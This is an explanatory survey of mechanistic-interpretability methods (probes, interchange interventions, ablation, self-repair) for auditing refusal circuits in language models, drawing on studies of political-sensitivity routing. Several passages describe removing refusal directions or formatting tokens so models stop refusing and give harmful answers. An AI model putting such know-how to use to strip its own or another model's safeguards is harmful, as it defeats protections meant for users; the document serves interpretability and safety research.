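# Interchange Interventions for Auditing Safety Circuits in Large Language Models

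## What a circuit audit examines

A circuit audit examines the internal parts of a language model that produce a particular behaviour, most often its refusal of a harmful or politically sensitive request. While the model processes a prompt, the auditor changes the activity of chosen parts and records the effect on the output. The technique comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs.

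Two models can both detect that a request is sensitive and still respond in opposite ways. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) asked GLM-Z1-9B, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, 32 English questions on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. The model gave detailed, historically accurate answers to all of them, including those about Tiananmen Square. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B refused all eight Tiananmen questions in a later set, as Frank reports in *How Alignment Routes* (2026). Yet for both models, a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to distinguish sensitive questions from matched innocuous ones. GLM-Z1-9B also refused when asked about Tiananmen in Chinese, although it had answered in English.

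Frank divides what happens between question and answer into detection (the model's internal activity encodes the sensitive concept), routing (a learned process maps that concept to a way of responding) and output (the response itself). He offers these stages as a description inferred from experiments, and did not directly observe them as separate modules. Behavioural tests cover output and classifiers trained on internal activity cover detection, but neither examines routing. This omission has practical consequences. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of harmful requests rewritten in code, points out that refusal rates cannot distinguish an encoding that degrades the model's representation of harm from one that only disrupts how the model later uses that representation. More or better safety training data would address the first problem, but the second needs a repair further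 downstream.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers, and the account of them here follows the survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Qwen3-8B). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps a running sum, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to:

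stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The final vector at each position is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the components have added there. This means a researcher can ask what a single component contributed, although the model rescales the stream before each component reads it, which complicates the answer slightly.

Attention heads move information between token positions. A head computes a query, a key and a value vector for each position. Its output at a position is a weighted average of the values at the positions it can attend to, and the match between the query and each key determines the weights. Each layer runs many heads in parallel. Across all layers, Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads and Qwen3-8B has 1,152.

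A head's result, *z*, has far fewer dimensions than the residual stream. Each head has its own slice, *W*, of a matrix called the output projection, which maps *z* to the stream's full width. The head contributes *Wz* to the stream, and the layer's attention output is the sum of these contributions over all its heads. The sum alone is not enough to recover one head's contribution. Researchers who want to change a single head therefore usually change *z*, before the projection combines it with the others.

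The remaining component is the feed-forward block, or multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. It expands the position's vector, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result back to the width of the residual stream. Barez and colleagues describe attention as mostly routing and combining information, and MLP blocks as often transforming it or retrieving facts. An audit that examines only attention heads therefore misses whatever the MLP blocks contribute to a behaviour.

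After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it and repeats the process. A head can affect that choice directly by writing a vector that raises the score of a word such as "sorry". It can also act indirectly, through later heads and MLP blocks that use its output. A head that works mainly through later components may matter a great deal even if it directly adds almost nothing to the score of any refusal word.

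### What probes establish

A probe is a classifier trained to predict some property of a prompt from a model's activations, the vectors the model produces while running. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Frank trained such probes on 48 prompts, half of them politically sensitive and half matched controls, and they reached 100% accuracy at every layer he tested in all nine models. Probes trained to distinguish food prompts from technology prompts also reached 100%. In Qwen3-8B, probes trained on randomly shuffled political labels reached 100% from the third layer on.

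The probe can fit shuffled labels because it has more weights than training prompts. With 48 prompts and 4,096 numbers per prompt, a linear probe has 4,096 weights with which to satisfy 48 equations. Unless some prompts' activations are exact linear combinations of others', some set of weights will reproduce any labelling, including a random one. Accuracy on the training prompts is therefore no evidence of whether the model encodes political sensitivity.

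On prompts the probes had not seen, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance, for probes trained on shuffled labels, while probes trained on true labels scored between 73% and 100% across eight models. Frank also ran a harder test, training on five political categories and testing on the sixth, such as Tibet or Hong Kong. Average accuracy ranged from 93.8% to 100%, with Qwen3-8B at 97.9% and GLM-Z1-9B at 100%. These figures are somewhat inflated because he chose the best layer for each model after seeing the results, and some categories contributed only two test prompts. For GLM-4-9B, accuracy averaged 78.8% over a preset band of middle layers, compared with 94.8% at the best layer. Still, probes trained on labels that matched no real category would not generalise like this, so it seems fair to conclude that the models encode a fairly general notion of political sensitivity.

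Hewitt and Liang introduced random labels as a check on probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They built control tasks that only the probe itself could have learned. The gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task, which they called selectivity, indicates how much of the result comes from the model.

A probe can pass these checks and still detect something the model doesn't use, such as information left over from earlier processing that no later component reads. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, compared what was decodable with what affected refusal in Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that accepts spoken requests. They calculated a refusal score by comparing the model's scores for refusal openers ("Sorry") and compliance openers ("Sure") as the first token of the reply. The contrast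 between harmful and benign requests was almost perfectly decodable at every language-model layer they tested, but removing it lowered the refusal score by about 0.1 at layer 8 and by 7.1 at layer 16.

Part of the larger effect probably reflects the wording of the benign prompts, which came from templates. With naturally worded prompts, the effect shrank to 1.79, though layer 8's effect was then only 0.03. Removing the contrast from layers 8 to 15 together also lowered the score by about 6, so it would be too strong to say that the early layers do nothing. Later layers may restore what is lost when the contrast is removed from a single layer, but layer 15 has a large effect of its own, and the experiment cannot show whether this restoration occurs.

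Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar mismatch within a single layer of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They broke the activations down into thousands of features and ranked them in two ways: by their weight in a truthfulness probe, and by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Removing features that appeared on both lists flipped the answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. This is one model on one task, but it shows that even a probe with some causal relevance can be a poor guide to which features most affect the model's answer.

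A model can also detect harmful prompts but rarely refuse them. Codestral-Mamba, a non-transformer code model, rarely refuses anything. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that a probe still separated harmful from benign prompts perfectly, and that amplifying the model's refusal signal never produced a refusal before the text became incoherent. In models that do refuse, Zhao, Huang and colleagues found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) that activations at the end of the user's instruction were grouped by harmfulness, while those at the formatting tokens that follow were grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. Leaving out those formatting tokens cut Llama-3-8B's refusals of harmful instructions from 96% to 59%.

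### Circuits, interventions and four questions

To test whether a model uses an internal value, researchers perform a causal intervention. They change the value during a run, let the rest of the model compute as usual, and compare the output with that of an unmodified run. They may remove a component's contribution (ablation) or replace the component's activation with its activation from another prompt (an interchange intervention, or swap).

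An audit usually examines a circuit. Barez and colleagues treat the model's computation as a graph, with components as nodes and information flow between them as edges. A circuit is a part of that graph whose components jointly contribute to a behaviour. An audit uses interventions to test the claim that particular components form such a circuit. Barez and colleagues caution that an analysis can find a real causal pathway and miss others that produce the same behaviour, so a confirmed circuit may not be the whole mechanism.

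An audit may examine which component matters, what information it carries, what depends on it, and whether the model's written answer changes. These questions require different measurements, and answering one does not answer the others.

If disabling an attention head makes refusal less likely, that is evidence that the head matters, but it doesn't show what information the head carries, because disabling it removes everything at once. Swapping activations between prompts that differ in a known respect is better suited to identifying that information. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, swapped progressively larger slices of moral content between 42 pairs of requests in OLMo-3-7B. The model's moral judgements changed more as the slices grew, while the effect on refusal levelled off at about what a single direction for harm produced. The full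 causal test covers only that model, and a smaller check on Llama-3.1-8B suggested instead that refusal draws on broad moral content.

Dependence concerns the edges of the circuit. If one head detects harm and another promotes refusal, both might be responding to some earlier component instead of the second depending on the first. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) tests this by swapping only the detection heads' output between harmful and neutral prompts and measuring the refusal heads' contribution. In five of six models, that contribution fell when the detection output came from the neutral prompt and rose when it came from the harmful one.

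None of this guarantees that the model's written answer will change. Foo and Lee lowered the refusal score by broadly similar amounts in four audio models, but the share of refusals that turned into harmful answers ranged from 75% in Qwen2.5-Omni to zero in DeSTA2.5. Some of that spread may come from how strongly each model leaned towards refusal to begin with. The content of the new answer also matters, because a count of refusals doesn't measure accuracy. When Frank removed the political-sensitivity direction from Qwen3-8B, outright refusals disappeared from a sample of 96 responses, but 39% described the wrong event (Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, for instance) and 1% were accurate.

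### Why refusal is the usual test case

Refusal is easy to recognise. All 300 of the Qwen2.5-Omni refusals that Foo and Lee had on file began with "I'm", and none of the 180 compliant answers began with "I", so the first token alone gives a quick score. In Frank's study, two raters of 128 Chinese-language responses agreed perfectly on which were refusals, but only moderately well on which were evasions. Public benchmarks such as HarmBench contain many harmful requests, and researchers can write a harmless control of the same form for many of them.

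The drawback of this convenience is that a model can withhold an answer without refusing. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that deflection, such as sending the user to official channels, made up 23% of Chinese models' answers to political requests in Chinese and 2% in English. Frank found that Qwen3-8B refused 4 of 16 political questions in Chinese, while its two Qwen3.5 successors refused none and received the maximum score for following the party line. A single automated judge assigned that score without human validation, so the drop in refusals is better supported than the score. It is also unclear whether circuits for refusal resemble those behind other safety behaviours, such as protecting private data or avoiding flattery.

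Frank's *How Alignment Routes* (the routing study) offers the most direct comparison of swaps with ablation on refusal. It analyses three small open-weight models in detail and screens nine more of up to 72 billion parameters. The paper first appeared in April 2026. By late October it had reached its sixth version and its claims had narrowed, so any figure from it has to be read with its version in mind.

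## How an interchange intervention works

In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs a model on one input, the base, and replaces some of its activations with those from its run on another input, the source. Many papers call this activation patching. Geiger, Richardson and Potts applied it to language models in 2020. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) connected it to causal abstraction, a formal theory of when a simple causal model accurately describes a more complicated system. Frank's routing study uses interchange interventions but omits most of the test for causal abstraction.

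### Testing a network against a simple algorithm

In Geiger and colleagues' method, the researcher first writes a small causal model of how the network might solve its task, then matches the causal model's variables to locations in the network. Finally, the researcher swaps activity at those locations to see whether the output changes as the causal model predicts.

Their example is a network that adds three digits, *a*, *b* and *c*. One hypothesis is that it adds *a* and *b* first and then adds *c*. The causal model for this hypothesis has an intermediate variable S = a + b and outputs S + c. Suppose the network stores S at a location L, some set of units partway through the network.

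Take 1, 2, 3 as the base and 4, 5, 6 as the source. Without any swap, the base gives 6. Replacing S in the causal model with its value on the source gives:

S = 4 + 5 = 9

output = 9 + 3 = 12

The researcher then performs the same intervention on the network. She runs it on 4, 5, 6 and stores the activity at L, then runs it on 1, 2, 3 and replaces the activity at L with the stored activity. If L holds a + b, the network must output 12.

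Other hypotheses about L give different outputs. If L held only *a*, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If it held the complete sum and later layers passed that on, the output would be 15, and if no later part of the network used L, the output would stay at 6. If L does hold S, using 2, 1, 9 as the source must also leave the output at 6, because S is still 3, even though the source's *c* is 9. A probe might still recover *c* from L, and Geiger and colleagues think the main advantage of swaps over probes is that they can expose such unused information.

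One correct prediction proves little, because the hypothesis requires the network and the causal model to agree for every ordered pair of base and source inputs. With three digits, there are a million such pairs. If the two agree on all of them, and a similar test succeeds for the location that holds *c*, the causal model is a "constructive abstraction" of the network, which means that every intervention on one of the model's variables has a counterpart in the network with the same effect. Even then, L might hold *a* and *b* separately, with the addition happening later, since swapping both would also give 12. To rule this out, the researcher has to test parts of L separately.

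A swap inserts only values that the network produces on some input, whereas a causal model also allows other values. For example, a researcher can set S to 40 in the causal model, even though no two digits add up to 40 and the network may have no corresponding activity. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), a theoretical paper, suggests that considering only values that arise in the network itself may be more natural for neural networks. The activity that a swap inserts at L is realistic on its own, but there may be no input that produces it together with the base's activity everywhere else.

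### Interchange intervention accuracy

Trained networks rarely agree with a causal model on every pair, so researchers count how often they do. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the network's output after a swap matches the causal model's output after the corresponding swap:

accuracy = pairs with matching outputs / all pairs tested

An accuracy of 1 means that the causal model predicted the result of every swap. But the score needs a baseline, because if a variable takes two values equally often, a random swap leaves it unchanged about half the time. The causal model predicts no change for those pairs, so even a location that doesn't affect the network's output would match that prediction. Geiger and colleagues therefore singled out "impactful" pairs, for which the swap changes the causal model's output.

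The researchers tried the method on BERT, an early transformer, which they had trained to judge the logical relation between two sentences containing quantifiers, negations and adjectives. BERT answered 88.5% of test examples correctly, compared with 46% for an LSTM, an older kind of network. One hypothesis was that the network works out how the two sentences' object phrases relate (whether "odd idea" implies "idea", for example) and then uses that relation to reach its answer. For each candidate location in the network, the researchers took 1,000 examples that it had answered correctly and swapped activity between all one million ordered pairs.

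The researchers then looked for the largest group of examples within which every swap, in both directions, gave the predicted answer. BERT had sizeable groups for almost all the intermediate variables they tested, while the LSTM's groups were much smaller. Using probes, they could read the object-phrase relation from nearly every location they examined, but using swaps, they found only a few locations where the network used it as predicted. Because the swaps worked on only some examples, they limited their explanation of BERT to those examples.

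Accuracy can also be high without distinguishing between circuits. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, tested GPT-2 on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Wang and colleagues had earlier assigned roles to 26 of GPT-2's attention heads on this task, including name-mover heads, which copy a name to the output, and subject-inhibition heads, which steer the name-mover heads away from the repeated name. Using 200 prompt pairs for each of three random seeds, Senthil Kumar compared a version of GPT-2 retrained to do the task through fewer connections, a circuit from the original weights with about the same accuracy, and the full original model.

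| What the swap targets | Retrained, smaller circuit | Circuit in original weights | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output variable (name movers) | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.995 |
| Intermediate variable (subject inhibition) | 0.930 | 0.735 | 0.645 |
| Control: heads without a known role | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Control: roles applied to a different task | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

For the output variable, the largest difference is 0.01, or two pairs in 200. Name movers write directly to the final word scores, so swapping their output is close to swapping the answer itself, and almost any working circuit would pass the test. The subject-inhibition signal still has to go through the name movers, and the results for it vary more. The near-zero control results show that not just any swap produces the predicted flip.

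Senthil Kumar acknowledges that the size of the circuit may explain part of that spread. When he cut the circuit in the original weights to the same number of connections as the retrained one, it performed at chance in two of the three seeds. In the third seed it still worked, and scored 0.845 on the intermediate variable, compared with 0.965 for the retrained circuit.

### Distributed alignment search

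The swaps described so far replace the output of whole units or whole heads. A network need not store its variables so neatly. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a tiny example, a network that computes "p and q". It codes false as 0 and true as 1, and has two hidden units:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

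h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network gets every ordinary input right: it outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are true. Suppose a researcher thinks that h₁ stores p. She takes a base in which p is false and q is true, and a source in which both are true. If she is right, giving h₁ its source value should change the base output to "true". But the source value of h₁ is 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94, so the total is only 1.54. The network still outputs "false", and the swap fails.

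The network stores p and q separately, along directions that combine both units. Rotating the pair (h₁, h₂) by 20 degrees recovers p and q exactly. If the researcher rotates the activity, swaps the coordinate that represents p and rotates back, the units become 0.60 and 1.28. Their total is 1.88, and the answer changes to "true" as predicted.

Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent (repeated small adjustments that reduce an error) to find the rotation for which swaps best match the causal model, without changing the network's weights. Geiger and colleagues tested it on a network that takes two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs contain equal objects or neither does. For a causal model with one variable per comparison, the learned rotation reached an accuracy of 1.00. A brute-force search over groups of whole units reached 0.60, and the whole-unit alignment closest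 to the learned rotation reached 0.73. These are the best of three runs, and the scores for the learned rotation come from the data used to fit it.

A search this flexible can also find structure that did not come from training. On networks with random weights, which performed at chance on the task, the search failed when the hidden layer was small, but its accuracy rose as the hidden layer grew to many times the size of the input. A high score in a large network should therefore be compared with the score in a random network of the same size.

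Even a perfect score may have more than one explanation. In a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, the search found directions that appeared to encode whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", again with an accuracy of 1.00. A further rotation split those directions almost perfectly into the identity of one word and the identity of the other (0.97 to 0.98). BERT was apparently storing the two words together in those directions, much as L in the addition network might hold *a* and *b* without their sum. The same check on the four-object network scored about 0.5, which is chance, so that network seems to store the comparison itself.

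### The single-head form used on refusal

In the routing study, Frank swaps one attention head at a time between a sensitive prompt and its matched control, and measures how far the model's behaviour shifts from that on one prompt towards that on the other. The study has no causal model that predicts an exact output like 12. These definitions come from the sixth version of the paper.

The outcome is a loss, which measures how unlikely the model finds a fixed piece of text. Frank has the model write a short answer to the control prompt and then scores that same answer under both prompts. The loss is the average of −log P over the answer's tokens, where P is the probability the model gives each token after the prompt and the answer so far. Write l(s) for the loss of the control answer under the sensitive prompt and l(c) for its loss under the control prompt. Then:

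gap = l(s) − l(c)

necessity = l(s) − l(s with the head's control activation)

sufficiency = l(c with the head's sensitive activation) − l(c)

The gap is normally positive because an answer to the control question is less likely to follow the sensitive question. Necessity is positive if patching the head's control activation into the run on the sensitive prompt makes the control answer more likely. Sufficiency is positive if patching the head's sensitive activation into the run on the control prompt makes the control answer less likely.

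Suppose the loss is l(s) = 3.0 under the sensitive prompt and l(c) = 1.0 under the control prompt, so the gap is 2.0. Replacing the head's activation under the sensitive prompt with its control activation lowers the loss to 2.9, so necessity is 3.0 − 2.9 = 0.1, or 5% of the gap. Replacing the head's activation under the control prompt with its sensitive activation raises the loss to 1.04, so sufficiency is 1.04 − 1.0 = 0.04, or 2% of the gap. The geometric mean probability per token rises from about 5.0% to 5.5% under the sensitive prompt and falls from about 36.8% to 35.3% under the control prompt.

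To report a percentage for a whole set of prompts, Frank divides the average necessity or sufficiency by the average gap. Averaging the percentages of individual pairs instead can give a very different result. For example, if one pair has a necessity of 0.1 and a gap of 2.0, and another has a necessity of 0.05 and a gap of 0.1, their percentages are 5% and 50%. Those average 27.5%, but dividing the averages gives 7.1%. Frank's method prevents pairs with almost no gap from dominating the result, though it also gives more weight to pairs with large gaps.

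For each matched pair and each head, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Generate a short answer from the control prompt, always taking the most probable token, and keep it fixed.
2. Score that answer under both prompts without any intervention. This gives l(s), l(c) and the gap.
3. Run the model on both prompts and store (cache) the head's result, *z*, at every prompt token.
4. Score the answer under the sensitive prompt again, this time overwriting the head's *z* with the stored control values. The fall in loss is the necessity.
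5. Score the answer under the control prompt with the stored sensitive values in place. The rise in loss is the sufficiency.

The overwriting happens just before the layer's output projection, where each head's output still occupies its own section of one long vector. If each head produces 128 numbers, the first head's output fills the first 128 entries, the second head's fills the next 128, and so on.

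Frank replaces the head's activation at every position that the two prompts have in common, but lets the head compute its own output at the answer positions. The swap can affect the first answer token directly, because the model predicts that token from the last position of the prompt. It affects later answer tokens only through components that attend to the altered prompt positions. The score may therefore understate the head's effect over a whole reply.

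When two prompts differ in length and positions are counted from the start, the end of the longer prompt keeps its original activations, including those at the position where the reply begins. If a name has more tokens in one prompt than in the other, the words after it are also at different positions. Control prompts with the same number of tokens would avoid both problems.

An earlier version of the paper described a different procedure, in which Frank swapped the head's activation only at the last prompt token and scored the result by direct logit attribution. This method measures how much components' own outputs favour answer words over refusal words. Both versions use the terms necessity and sufficiency, but their numbers are not comparable.

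An interchange intervention takes roughly four forward passes (runs of the model) per pair and head. With 120 pairs, ten heads need about 4,800 passes, while all 1,152 heads in Qwen3-8B would need about 553,000. Frank tested only ten heads in that model, chosen using methods that require less computation, so the swaps could not reveal an important head that those methods had missed.

### What necessity and sufficiency are taken to mean

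Necessity and sufficiency are matters of degree here, unlike in everyday use. The model can still refuse without a head whose necessity is 5%, and a head with a sufficiency of 2% will rarely produce a refusal. A head can also score high on one measure and low on the other. If refusal depends on two heads acting together, restoring either one to its control state may weaken the refusal a good deal, so necessity is high. Sufficiency is low because giving the control run only one head's sensitive activation does little. If either head is enough by itself, sufficiency is high but necessity is low, because the other head can still produce the refusal when the researcher swaps one.

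Frank treats a head with positive necessity and positive sufficiency as a candidate trigger, or gate, meaning an upstream head whose state helps start the process that leads to refusal. He treats a head with necessity but little sufficiency as a candidate amplifier, a later head that strengthens the push towards refusal once it has begun. For his statistical test, he multiplies average necessity by average sufficiency and counts negative averages as zero. The worked example would score 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004, and a head with no positive sufficiency scores zero, however large its necessity. In Llama-3.3-70B, he found a head with 2.0% necessity but slightly negative sufficiency, and did not count it as having the signature of a trigger.

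The reasoning behind these labels is plausible but not conclusive. A swap pastes in the output that the head already computed on the sensitive prompt, including any amplification, so an amplifier could have an effect even in a control run that lacks the signal it amplifies. A late head that writes directly towards refusal words could therefore show positive sufficiency without triggering anything. Frank calls joint necessity and sufficiency an "operational" signature, meaning that the procedure itself defines it, which seems about right. The signature identifies heads worth testing further, but other evidence is needed to show that a particular head comes first and that later ones depend on it.

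This form of the test also reveals less about what a head carries. In the addition example, the causal model predicts 12, so an output of 9 or 15 would refute it. Here the only prediction is whether the loss will rise or fall. One of Frank's pairs is "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and "What happened at the Berlin Wall in 1989?" The control answer is presumably about Berlin. If a head carries only the name of the place, patching in its Berlin activation could make that answer more likely under the Tiananmen prompt, and patching in its Tiananmen activation could make it less likely under the Berlin prompt. The head would then have positive necessity and sufficiency without playing any part in refusal. Averaging over many pairs doesn't remove this problem if the two prompts in every pair differ in topic.

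To test a stated algorithm, a researcher would also have to specify what the gate represents and how that affects the response. She might propose that the gate holds a single yes-or-no variable, "sensitive", and that the model refuses when it is yes. If so, swapping the gate's activation between two refused prompts on different subjects should leave the refusal intact, and swapping it between two harmless prompts should also change nothing. If either swap changed the response, the gate must hold more than the proposed variable. The single-head procedure doesn't test these predictions because it compares only sensitive prompts with their controls.

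A stated algorithm would also have to specify which later heads use the gate's output. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a paper on the theory behind these methods, defines a recursive version of the swap that could test this. The researcher runs the control prompt with the gate's sensitive activation inserted and records a later head's activation. She then runs the control prompt again without changing the gate, inserting only the later head's recorded activation. If the model moves towards refusal, at least some of the gate's effect can pass through that head. Frank instead tests the dependence by setting the gate's output to zero and measuring how the later heads' contributions change, so that part of his audit is an ablation.

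## What per-head ablation removes and what it can miss

To ablate an attention head, a researcher overwrites its output, *z*, with a value that does not depend on the current prompt. The choice of value affects the size of the change in the outcome and sometimes its direction.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Zero ablation sets every number in *z* to zero. Mean ablation inserts the head's average output over a set of prompts. Resample ablation inserts the head's output on another prompt, usually an unrelated one. A swap resembles resample ablation, but the researcher picks the other prompt to differ from the current one in a known way. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, even call it "interchange ablation".

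To compare these, split the head's result on a given prompt into two parts:

z = m + d

Here *m* is the head's average output over a set of prompts and *d* is the deviation from that average on this prompt.

| Intervention on the sensitive prompt | New value of z | What remains of the head's output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Nothing |
| Mean ablation | m | The average |
| Resample ablation | m + d′ | The average, plus the deviation d′ of an unrelated prompt |
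| Swap | z on the matched control | Whatever the two prompts have in common |

Suppose a head pushes towards refusal with a strength of 1.2 on sensitive prompts and 1.0 on all others. Zero ablation on a sensitive prompt removes the whole 1.2. Swapping in the head's output from the matched control, or from any other non-sensitive prompt, removes only 0.2. Mean ablation removes 0.1 if half the prompts in the average are sensitive, and nothing if all of them are. Zero ablation therefore measures the head's entire effect, including any constant push that doesn't depend on the prompt, while a swap measures only what changes between two prompts.

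Zero ablation can give later components an input they never learned to handle, because a head may never have output exactly zero during training. Resampling inserts realistic values, but they carry content from the unrelated prompts they came from. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) drew replacements from 15 other prompts and found that the effect varied a lot from prompt to prompt.

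A small, informal experiment from 2026 on one layer of Gemma-2-2B illustrates how much the choice between zero and mean ablation can matter. It measured the strength of a feature, a pattern in the model's activations that responded to the second occurrence of a word or phrase. Zeroing one head cut the feature by 57%, while mean ablation of the same head raised it by 7%. The experimenter attributed the difference to zero being an unnatural value for the head's output, which is plausible. But the average came from the test prompts themselves, which all contained a repetition. If the head signalled "repetition" on every prompt, its average output would include that signal, and mean ablation would leave it in place. For another head and another feature, both methods gave a drop of about 30%.

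### Changing one direction

The routing study screens heads with a narrower intervention, which changes *z* along a single direction *q* and leaves the rest alone:

z′ = z − a(z·q)q

The dot product z·q measures how far *z* extends along the unit vector *q*. To find *q*, Frank starts from a direction in the residual stream that separates sensitive prompts from controls. He then looks for the direction in the head's smaller space that the output projection maps most closely onto the residual-stream direction.

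The number *a* sets the strength. If z = (3, 4) and q = (1, 0), then a = 1 gives (0, 4), which removes the component along *q*. Values between 0 and 1 only weaken it. Frank uses a = 5, which gives (−12, 4), so the component along *q* is four times as large as before and points the other way.

The main text of his paper calls this attenuating the direction, which seems misleading, although an appendix gives the formula and explains that it is not an exact projection. A head that normally adds a little to the sensitivity signal now subtracts a lot from it. If the model responded linearly, the effect would be five times that of removing the component. A high score therefore shows that the outcome responds to this direction in this head, but it doesn't measure how much the head contributes in an ordinary run. Frank also applies the change at every token position, including the answer's, whereas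 his swaps alter only the prompt positions. For both reasons, a directional effect of 5% of the gap is not comparable to a necessity of 5%.

### Removing the right head

An ablation can also go wrong if it is applied at the wrong point in the layer. Setting a head's *z* to zero before the output projection removes only that head's contribution. The output projection then mixes the heads together, so every number in the layer's output can contain something from all of them. Zeroing the first block of numbers in that output therefore doesn't isolate the first head.

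If two heads produce the numbers 2 and 3, and the output projection writes their sum and difference, the layer's output is (5, −1). Without the first head, it would be (3, −3). Zeroing the first number of the output instead gives (0, −1), which removes only part of each head's contribution.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in an existing implementation and measured its consequences in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. In the task, the model sees four words, a full stop and the first three words again, and should produce the fourth. Huang zeroed each head in turn, once correctly and once with the shortcut. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.057, and no head was among the five with the largest effects in both. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001 and the top fives again had no head in common.

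The shortcut runs without an error and produces a plausible ranking, so a reader cannot detect it from the results. Frank's zero ablations, directional interventions and swaps avoid this problem because they all act on *z* before the projection.

### Telling a specific effect from general damage

Huang also shows how measuring accuracy can hide an ablation's effect. GPT-2 small produced the right fourth word 99.5% of the time. When accuracy is that high, an ablation can greatly lower the probability of the right word without changing the model's first choice. On a second task, adding two numbers between 1 and 20, the model was never right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy.

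The log probability of the right answer does not have these limits. On the copying task it averaged −0.83 nats (natural-log units), a probability of about 44%, so it had plenty of room to fall even though the model almost always ranked the right word first. Refusal rates have the same weakness as accuracy when a model refuses nearly everything or nearly nothing, which is one reason to score interventions on a loss, as Frank does.

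Even with a good measure, the largest effect in a ranking may not be unusual. Huang used 100 examples to pick the five heads with the largest effects and another 100 to test them. On the new examples, ablating one of these heads lowered the log probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, which reduces its probability by about a third. The average was 0.029 nats for random sets of five heads and 0.051 nats for sets of other heads from the same layers. None of the 1,000 sets of either kind reached 0.412.

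The effect on copying is therefore real, but the heads might not be specialised for copying. Ablating them also lowered the log probability of the right answer in arithmetic by about 0.27 nats, so the difference between the tasks was only 0.139 nats. About 8% of random sets of heads showed a difference at least that large (p = 0.078). When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 examples per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274. The same test succeeded in DistilGPT2, where the difference was 0.492 nats, compared with 0.023 for random heads (p = 0.001), so the failure applies to the five heads in GPT-2 small and not to ablation in general.

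A refusal audit runs the same risk. If zeroing a head makes a model refuse less, the head may carry a refusal signal, or the model may simply have become worse at following its usual response patterns. Measuring the same ablation's effect on an unrelated task helps to distinguish these explanations. Huang tried only zero ablation, so part of the 0.412 nats could come from setting the head's output to an unnatural value.

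### Self-repair

Ablation can also understate what a head does, because later components may make up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair.

McGrath and colleagues ablated whole attention layers, rather than single heads, in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They compared each layer's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the score of the model's preferred next token, with its total effect, which is how far that score falls when they ablate the layer and let everything after it respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablating a layer also deprives later layers of its output.

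When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 raised the same token's score more than before. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the preferred token's score, lowered it less once the attention layer that raised it was gone. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected of causing this kind of compensation. Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training and so rewards backups.

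Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing for individual heads, on general text and in several model families. They define it as:

self-repair = change in score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token. It sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model predicted better without the head.

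Some of this repair involves no backup component at all. Before the model computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a scaling factor, S, that grows with the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the new factor, S′, is smaller too, and everything left in the stream counts for more:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

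Suppose the original score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The change is 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda think rescaling may account for around 30% of self-repair, though they treat this as a rough indication. Zero ablation tends to change the scale the most. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, zeroing could raise the correct token's score even where the head had been increasing it. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation, or holding the scaling factor fixed while ablating.

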